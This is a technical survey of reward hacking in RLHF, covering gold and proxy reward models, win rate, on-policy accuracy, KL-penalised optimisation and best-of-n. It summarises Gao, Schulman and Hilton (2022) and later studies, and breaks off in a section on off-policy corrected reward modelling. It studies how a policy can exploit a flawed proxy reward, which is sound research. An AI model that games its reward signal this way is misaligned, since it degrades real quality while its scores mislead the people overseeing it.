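# Gold reward-model win rate and proxy reward accuracy as joint measures of reward hacking

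## Reward models, policies and the two measurements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates people's judgements, so when this training goes on for long enough, the scores tend to keep rising after the responses have stopped improving, and sometimes while the responses get much worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation.

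Studying reward hacking requires checking response quality at many points in a training run, and asking people each time would be slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a stronger reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgement. The weaker reward model that supplies the training signal is called the proxy. Researchers can then track two numbers during training. The gold win rate is the share of prompts on which the gold model scores the language model's response above a fixed reference response, and it measures how good the responses are. On-policy accuracy is the share of pairs of the language model's own responses that the proxy ranks in the same order as the gold model. It measures how reliable the training signal still is on the responses the model now produces.

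### From demonstrations to a reward model

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and training changes those probabilities.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model that has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus and train it to imitate example responses, such as human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The result is the starting policy, $\pi_0$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that imitation is limited because good examples are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come down to one correct response. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

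Developers sample two responses to the same prompt from the starting policy, $\pi_0$, and an annotator picks the better one. Each comparison adds a triple to the reward model's training data: the prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes overoptimisation to the fact that the reward model learns only from responses that $\pi_0$ produced, but later has to score responses from a policy that has moved away from $\pi_0$.

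To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

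$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

When the winning response leads by 2 points, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. The loss is 0.74 when the winning response trails by 0.1 and 8.0 when it trails by 8. Each of the last two pairs counts as one error in the accuracy, so two reward models can have the same accuracy and very different losses.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. This holds even if the added constant varies from prompt to prompt. Comparisons can therefore determine a reward model's scores only relative to one another, as Liu and colleagues note, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

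### Optimising the policy

Once the reward model is ready, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Without some restraint the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge it for moving, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

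The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that were rare under $\pi_0$. A policy that always gives a response to which $\pi_0$ assigned a probability of 1% has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses that the reward model learned from, where its scores are most likely to be right. It does not depend on quality, so a move towards better responses is penalised as much as an equally large move towards worse ones.

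In practice, many algorithms work on small groups of responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the policy produces several responses to a prompt, eight in most runs. Each response gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so it reinforces a bad response if the proxy scores it above the group's average.

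### The gold-model setup

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the gold-model version of this pipeline in 2022, and later experiments have largely kept its shape. Ono and colleagues run it in four stages:

1. They fine-tune a base model on reference responses to obtain the starting policy.
2. They sample two responses per prompt from the starting policy, and the gold model labels one of them as better.
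3. They train the proxy on the labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. They optimise the policy against the proxy, and evaluate the result with the gold model, whose scores play no part in the policy updates.

In their main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues use policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with proxies of the same size. The gold model is Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, for the larger ones. The proxy has to be weaker than the gold model because they compare this setup to a large reward model learning from people, whose judgement is more complex still.

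The gold model is also more consistent than people are, though this doesn't mean it agrees with them. Ackermann and colleagues always label the response with the higher gold score as the winner, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model the lower-scoring response would sometimes win. Their preference data therefore contain no random disagreement, so the proxy's errors must come from too little data, too small a model, or a change in the policy.

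### The two measurements

Write $r$ for the proxy score and $g$ for the gold score. With $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the reference response to a prompt, the gold win rate of a policy is

$$W(\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big(g(x,y) > g(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

For on-policy accuracy, draw two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt independently from the current policy, and leave out ties:

$$A(\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\Big(\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\big(g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2)\big) > 0\Big)$$

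The product is positive when the proxy and gold model rank the pair in the same order. A proxy that ranked pairs at random would score 50%. Because the pairs come from the current policy, researchers have to sample and score new ones throughout training; Ono and colleagues do so every 50 steps.

Fixed-set accuracy uses the same comparison on a test set of pairs that never changes. It takes less work to measure, and it is what people usually mean by a reward model's accuracy. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) objects that the policy may hardly ever produce the pairs in such a set.

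To illustrate these numbers, suppose a policy can give only five responses to a prompt and the reference response has a gold score of 2.5.

| Response | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Proxy score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The proxy is perfect on A to D, but it scores E, the worst response, far above the rest. Consider four policies, each of which divides its probability equally among the responses it gives.

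| Policy gives | Gold win rate | On-policy accuracy | Fixed-set accuracy on A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| C, D | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D, E | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| E only | 0% | undefined | 100% |

The rows could be successive moments in one training run, in which the policy improves, discovers E, and ends up giving only E. The win rate is 50% both for the policy that mixes A to D and for the one that mixes D and E, so it cannot distinguish them, even though further training would improve the first and worsen the second. The proxy pushes the first policy towards D. For the second, in a group made up of one D and one E, the average proxy score is 7, so D gets an advantage of −3 and E gets +3. Gold scores would have given D an advantage of +2 and E one of −2. Every update therefore goes the wrong way, and on-policy accuracy is 0%.

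Fixed-set accuracy stays at 100% throughout because the test set does not contain E. When the policy gives only E, every pair is a tie, so on-policy accuracy is undefined. On-policy accuracy can be computed only if the policy's responses vary, and heavy optimisation can remove that variety.

### Reading the win rate

Many researchers also report the policy's mean gold score, but the scale is arbitrary, so a score means little on its own. Among the sample outputs that Ono and colleagues print, the human-written summary of one Reddit post has a gold score of −0.44, while the reference list of seven famous places in Colorado has 7.81. On the summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues and Ono and colleagues each report a policy that beats the human-written summaries on 60% of prompts, even though its mean gold score of about −8.4 looks like failure.

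A win rate has a natural midpoint, 50%, at which the policy beats the reference as often as it loses, and a single prompt with extreme scores cannot dominate it. However, it ignores how much better one response is than the other, and it depends entirely on the choice of reference. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A response that opens with a token refusal and then supplies malicious instructions may well beat one that supplies them outright, but it is still unacceptable.

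The win rate also becomes less sensitive near 100%, so a policy that already beats the reference on almost every prompt can keep improving, or begin to deteriorate, with little visible effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response needs a reward lead of 2.2 points to raise its chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 90%, another 2.4 to reach 99%, and another 2.3 to reach 99.9%. According to *Preference learning made easy*, average reward under the Bradley-Terry assumption equals the win rate on a logit scale plus a constant, and the logit scale spreads out the differences near 100% that percentages compress.

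The ceiling is easy to calculate for best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any training. If that response is compared by proxy score with one further draw from the starting policy, the further draw is the best of all $n+1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$. The selected response therefore wins with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 91% for 10 draws and 99% for 100. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) shows that, when proxy errors are normally distributed, the amount by which the proxy overrates the selected response grows without bound as $n$ increases.

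Win rates also crowd together near the top when the judge is a gold reward model. Ono and colleagues report 21 runs in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against proxies fitted to at least five preference pairs per prompt. The final win rates were all between 90% and 97%, while the proxies' average on-policy accuracy ranged from 67% to 76%. Each figure comes from a single run, so we can learn very little from a gap of a point or two between win rates that high.

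### How a mostly accurate proxy can lower quality

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because optimising against a proxy with better-than-chance accuracy can still lower the gold score. Suppose the policy starts out uniform over all five responses, A to E. The proxy now orders six of the ten possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 60%, but optimising against it lowers the gold score from the first step. This follows from a standard identity for reweighted probability distributions.

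For a fixed proxy, the objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution:

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Here $Z_t(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A weaker penalty means a larger $t$, so raising $t$ from zero traces out harder and harder optimisation. Take the logarithm of $\pi_t$ and differentiate. The derivative of $\log Z_t(x)$ is the policy's mean proxy score on that prompt, which gives

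$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_t(y\mid x) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\,r$$

Each response gains or loses probability according to its lead over the average, which is its advantage. The expected gold score is the sum of $g(x,y)\,\pi_t(y\mid x)$ over all responses, so its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\,g = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big(g\,\big(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\,r\big)\Big) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r, g)$$

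A little more optimisation against the proxy raises the mean gold score if proxy and gold scores covary positively over the policy's current responses to a prompt, and lowers it if they covary negatively. With many prompts, the same rule applies to the average of the per-prompt covariances.

To connect this with accuracy, draw two responses independently from $\pi_t$ and write $r_1, r_2, g_1, g_2$ for their scores. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

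$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r,g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big((r_1-r_2)(g_1-g_2)\big)$$

These are the products that appear in the definition of on-policy accuracy. Accuracy depends only on how many of them are positive, while the covariance also depends on their size.

For the uniform policy over A to E, the products of the proxy and gold score differences sum to 20 across the six pairs among A to D. The four pairs that include E have products of −9, −16, −21 and −24, which sum to −70. The average product over all 25 ways of drawing two responses in order, repeats included, is −4. The covariance is half of that, −2, so the mean gold score starts at 2 and begins to fall at a rate of 2 per unit of $t$. Low accuracy can also occur with a positive covariance. If A, B, C and D had gold scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and E had a gold score of 10, accuracy would be only 40%, but the covariance would be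 +8 and optimisation would raise the mean gold score.

Few starting policies give their most exploitable response as often as 20% of the time. Suppose instead that $\pi_0$ gives E 1% of the time and splits the other 99% equally among A, B, C and D.

| $t$ | KL divergence | Mean proxy score | Mean gold score | Gold win rate | On-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.58 | 2.48 | 49.5% | 97.4% |
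| 0.25 | 0.09 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 58.5% | 85.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 4.95 | 2.25 | 53.4% | 47.9% |
| 1 | 3.95 | 9.43 | 0.30 | 7.7% | 2.4% |

The covariance is positive at first, about 1.05, and the policy improves as it shifts probability from A and B towards C and D. Meanwhile, E gains probability faster than any of the others. The gold score peaks near $t = 0.25$, where the covariance passes through zero, although the proxy still orders 85% of pairs correctly. Accuracy has been falling since the start, which gives some warning here, but an accuracy of 85% does not by itself identify the turning point.

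At $t = 0.5$, the mean gold score is below its starting value, but the win rate is still above its starting value. If we replace $g$ in the identity with an indicator that equals 1 when the response beats the reference, the covariance of that indicator with the proxy score gives the rate at which the win rate changes.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on a similar picture. The proxy must correlate with true reward over the starting policy's behaviour, and optimising it counts as hacking when true reward ends up lower than the starting policy's. By that definition, the policies at $t = 0.5$ and $t = 1$ are hacking. The broader usage counts any stretch where the proxy score rises and gold quality does not, so hacking begins at the peak in gold quality.

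A version of the identity for finite changes needs only the starting policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\,g - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\,g = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\ \frac{e^{t\,r}}{Z_t}\right)$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this form to a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They warn that a few rare responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as optimisation gets stronger, as E does in the example. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same form to estimate, before any training, how much an optimised policy could gain. Their estimates use samples from the starting policy, so they can miss the effect of rare responses. If $\pi_0$ gives E once in a hundred times, a sample of 50 responses has a 60% chance of not including it.

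Real training does not follow the path of $\pi_t$ exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods with the theoretical optimum at equal KL divergence. Best-of-n came close, but proximal policy optimisation, long the standard algorithm for RLHF, fell well short. The covariance gives the direction in which the proxy pushes a policy at a given moment, but the algorithm determines how far and how fast the policy moves.

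## Gao, Schulman and Hilton 2022: gold and proxy scores as optimisation increases

By 2022, developers had often seen policies overfit their reward models, but nobody had measured the effect carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it with the gold-model setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and their curves are still usually used to illustrate reward hacking.

### The experiment

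The policies were models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. Most experiments used one with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, and kept the other 10,000 to measure the proxies' loss.

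They then optimised against the proxies with best-of-n sampling and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. To make scores comparable, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy's mean was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They reported mean gold scores, not win rates.

### Two curves with a peak

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a formula that later work showed to be an upper bound, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

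$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own fitted coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. This $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose the reward scores under the starting policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting the policy by $e^{t\,r}$ raises the mean score by $t\sigma^2$ and produces a KL divergence of $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is linear in $d$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, for other distributions, the exact gain is the penalty coefficient times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. If proxy and gold scores were jointly normal, the gold score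 would also rise linearly, though less steeply, and would never fall.

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients with a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional form, the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. The gold score still rises, but by less than the proxy score. If the gold score and the noise are normal with equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is expected to score only 1 point above average on gold.

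A fall in the gold score needs another cause, and Gao et al. expect this to be mostly the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the relation between proxy and gold scores changes outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They link this form to $\beta$ but did not test the explanation separately.

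Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and reinforcement learning at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The coefficients in this example are illustrative:

| | Best-of-n ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$) | Reinforcement learning ($\alpha = 0.55$, $\beta = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | 2 | 5.75 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 33 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.00 | 1.15 |
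| KL divergence where the gold score is back to 0 | 16 | 245 |

A divergence of 4 corresponds to about 147 draws per prompt, and one of 16 to about 24 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start, where it has an infinite slope. They found no good formula for the proxy scores.

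As in the example, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to degrade it. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either score, so policies with the same divergence can have been optimised by very different amounts. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

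These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. The curve for a single prompt can be erratic, as with the best-of-n answers Gao, Schulman and Hilton print for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Draws | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
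| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scores the pothole answer slightly above the traditional answer, a sponge, so a rising gold score is not always an improvement either.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores, and their gold-score curves bent downward less as optimisation increased. With the policy and data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fit all the proxies, while $\beta$ decreased as proxy size increased.

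More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size had a loss close to that of random guessing ($\log 2$, or 0.693). Repeating the same data made little difference. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for a single pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence for their hypothesis that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data.

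Policy size mattered less than Gao, Schulman and Hilton had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes.

### The KL penalty and retraining

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. Penalised runs followed the same gold curve as unpenalised runs but settled at an earlier point on it, which Gao and colleagues compare to stopping the training early. In their setup, a penalty could keep a policy from going far past the peak gold score but could not raise that peak. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

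They were more hopeful about retraining the proxy on fresh labels as the policy moves. Suppose that $k$ successive proxies each take the policy a distance of $d/k$, with the same coefficients every time. Adding up the $k$ gains gives

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the illustrative coefficients above, splitting a distance of 5.75 into four rounds would add about 1.6 to a gold score of 1.15. This figure is calculated from the fitted curve, not measured in an experiment. The calculation must fail for large $k$ because the formula is unreliable over very short distances.

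### A 2026 law for the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is limited to $K$ and the proxy was trained on $M$ comparisons, the largest achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

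Their argument treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which a fraction $p$ suits any given prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of any other response, so the most that a policy can do is pick the best of about $2pM$. The best of $m$ normal draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean in expectation. The KL limit imposes a second ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and together they give

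$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

It follows that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies of each size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest mean gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxies, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

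This is strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish very quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxies, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when their labels were noisy. With the two larger sizes and clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better.

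The law explains the early $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ rise that Gao and colleagues saw and adds the missing dependence on data. It does not explain the fall, because the proxy in the proof is the expected gold score given the comparisons, and raising the average of such a proxy always raises the average gold score equally. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses but did not train any policies, so we don't yet know whether reinforcement learning follows the same law.

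### Best-of-n and the top of the proxy's range

Best-of-n shows most clearly that a proxy's average accuracy can fail to reveal reward hacking. The model that produces the responses never changes, so the proxy's accuracy on random pairs of them is the same for every $n$, but the gold score of the selected response can rise and then fall as $n$ increases.

The policy in the earlier example gives response E 1% of the time and splits the rest equally among A to D. E has the lowest gold score but the highest proxy score, so best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the $n$ draws. The chance that it appears is $1 - 0.99^n$.

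| $n$ | Mean proxy score | Mean gold score | Gold win rate | Accuracy on random pairs | Accuracy on pairs of selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 2.48 | 49.5% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 3.87 | 3.47 | 90.1% | 97.4% | 85.0% |
| 8 | 4.37 | 3.59 | 91.9% | 97.4% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 4.88 | 3.40 | 85.1% | 97.4% | 5.4% |
| 64 | 6.85 | 2.10 | 52.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| 256 | 9.54 | 0.31 | 7.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% |

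The gold score peaks at seven draws. The last column treats best-of-n as a policy and shows its on-policy accuracy, measured on pairs of the responses it selects. This accuracy collapses because more and more of these pairs consist of one D and one E.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the general case. Rank a prompt's possible responses by proxy score and let $u$ be a response's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If $Q(u)$ is the average gold score at position $u$, the expected gold score of best-of-n is

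$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\; n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

The weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$ as $n$ grows. With 64 draws, almost half of it lies above the 99th percentile, so a defect confined to the top 1% of responses can determine the outcome while barely affecting accuracy on random pairs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that performance depends more on how faithful the proxy is among high-quality responses than on its overall error.

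Not every proxy error causes harm. If the proxy adds the same constant to every gold score, as Wahi points out, it selects exactly the same responses as the gold model would. Gui and colleagues show that $V(n)$ can turn down only if $Q(u)$ does. For gold scores within a fixed range and errors that do not depend on them, the outcome turns on how often very large errors occur:

- With normally distributed errors, more draws never lower the expected gold score.
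- With Laplace errors, whose large values are more common, the gold score reaches a plateau.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student's t distribution, extreme proxy scores eventually carry no information, and the gold score drifts back to the average of a random response.

Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n do worse than random selection if they vary most for bad responses, because the highest proxy scores then go to bad responses with large positive errors. In one simulation of this kind, the gold score fell even though the proxy's ranking accuracy was 82.8%.

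Gui and colleagues also produced a fall in correctness with real reward models. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored the same answers in different formats. When the Tulu reward model received both question and answer, the share of correct selections did not fall significantly. When it received only the answer, the share peaked at 4 draws and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256. The average correctness of Tulu's top 1% of answers went from 5 points above the overall average to 3 points below it.

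Such failures were rare in a broader set of public data, and all of them occurred in code generation. However, those data contained only 32 responses per prompt, which gives a 28% chance of including a response from the top 1%. In the same data, ordinary ranking accuracy and a statistic based on the proxy's top-ranked responses were about equally good at predicting where limiting $n$ would help. Average accuracy is therefore still useful for comparing reward models, although it cannot identify the number of draws at which a particular model starts to fail.

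### Label noise and the amount of data

In the first of two best-of-n experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They altered the proxy so that, among the top-scoring summaries, its score fell as the true score rose. Reversing the order within the top 5% misranks just one random pair in 400, but the true reward still eventually fell as the number of draws grew. Soft best-of-n, which picks among the candidates at random but favours those with higher proxy scores, did roughly 10% better than best-of-n from about 50 draws on.

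The second experiment used proxies with natural errors. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, and the proxies had 44 million parameters. Khalaf and colleagues trained them on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 gold-labelled pairs, with either clean labels or 25% label noise, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each.

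Some proxies led to reward hacking even with clean labels, but label noise made it more pronounced. The rise and fall in gold score was also more apparent with less training data. But more data did not always help, since some proxies lowered the gold score from the first extra draw. In a few noisy runs with 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, the gold score stayed flat or fell over a long range and then rose at large $n$.

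Aouad and colleagues found that noise had a milder effect. About a third of their noisy labels differed from the clean ones, yet the peak gold score still grew steadily with the amount of data. The kind of noise may explain part of the difference. Aouad's team drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which mostly flips close comparisons, whereas Khalaf and colleagues added noise at random, which could also flip pairs where one response was clearly better.

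Khalaf and colleagues also state an overly broad theorem: for any bounded gold reward, the gold score under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. For example, if the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere, its expected value is 40% with one draw, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000, so it turns twice. Gui and colleagues' result that $V(n)$ has no more turns than $Q(u)$ is safer. The number of turns matters in practice because stopping at the first fall in the gold score is certain to find the best $n$ only if there is a single peak.

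### A near-perfect win rate under the proxy

A win rate judged by the proxy does not reveal any of this, because it is $n/(n+1)$ however poor the proxy is. The proxy overrates the selected response by an amount that grows with $n$, which *Privacy Without Regret* bounds at about $\sqrt{\log n}$ when errors are normally distributed. The gold score can rise at the same time, so growing error does not by itself mean that quality is falling.

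The paper's experiments, which score answers by their correctness, show how widely the results can vary. With 4,096 draws, the win rate under the proxy is 99.98% for every reward model. These are the changes in accuracy relative to the unaided policy, Phi-3-Mini-Instruct, in per cent:

| Test | Oasst, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | Armo, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −5.2 | −1.9 | +7.6 | +6.5 |
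| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | +2.5 | +5.5 | −12.7 | +8.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | −5.2 | +2.1 | +10.8 | +6.1 |

The Llama reward model gave the largest gain on two tests and the largest loss on the third, so whether heavy selection with a proxy helps or hurts depends on the task as well as the proxy.

### When the proxy starts to misrank responses

The curves in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that hacking occurred, because the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. They do not show when the proxy began to misrank the policy's responses, because a gap between the two scores can open without any new ranking errors. Regressional error produces a gap from the first step, and a proxy that doubled every gold score would also produce one while ranking every pair correctly.

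The gold score can keep rising after the proxy's accuracy has started to fall, so the peak in the gold score doesn't show when the change began either. In the five-response example, accuracy on the selected responses had already dropped from 97% to 85% by four draws, but the gold score rose until seven. Gao and colleagues measured their proxies' loss on held-out pairs from the original dataset, which stayed the same as the policy moved. To find when the first misrankings occurred, researchers would need to sample new pairs from the policy at each stage of training and score them with both models.

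## Off-policy corrected reward modelling: accuracy restored as the policy moves

In July 2025, Ackermann and colleagues proposed a way to keep a proxy accurate as the policy changes, without collecting new labels. They treat reward hacking as a case of distribution shift, which occurs when a model makes predictions about data unlike its training data. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, refits the proxy to the original comparisons several times during training. Each refit gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is more likely to produce.

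### Why more data does not solve the problem

A proxy usually cannot reproduce the gold model exactly, so even the best-fitting proxy misranks some pairs. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss tends to concentrate the errors on pairs that are rare in the training data, and those pairs may become common once the policy has moved.

Suppose the responses to a prompt are short, medium or long, with lengths 1, 2 and 3 and gold scores 1, 3 and 2. The proxy's score can only be a constant times the length. The starting policy gives the short response 45% of the time, the medium one 45% and the long one 10%. A later policy gives them 5%, 45% and 50% of the time.

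| Pair | Better response | Chance under starting policy | Chance under later policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, medium | Medium | 40.5% | 4.5% | 0.11 |
| Short, long | Long | 9% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Medium, long | Medium | 9% | 45% | 5 |

On the starting policy's pairs, the loss is lowest when the constant is positive. The proxy then prefers longer responses and ranks 85% of the pairs correctly. It ranks only 17% of the later policy's pairs correctly, although a negative constant would rank 83% of them correctly. A larger sample from the starting policy would estimate the positive constant more precisely but would not improve accuracy on the later policy's pairs.

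In general, let $r^\circ$ be the proxy with the lowest expected loss on the starting policy's pairs and $r^*$ the one with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's pairs. Writing $L_\pi$ for the expected loss on pairs from $\pi$, it follows from these definitions that

$$L_\pi(r^\circ) \;\ge\; L_\pi(r^*)$$

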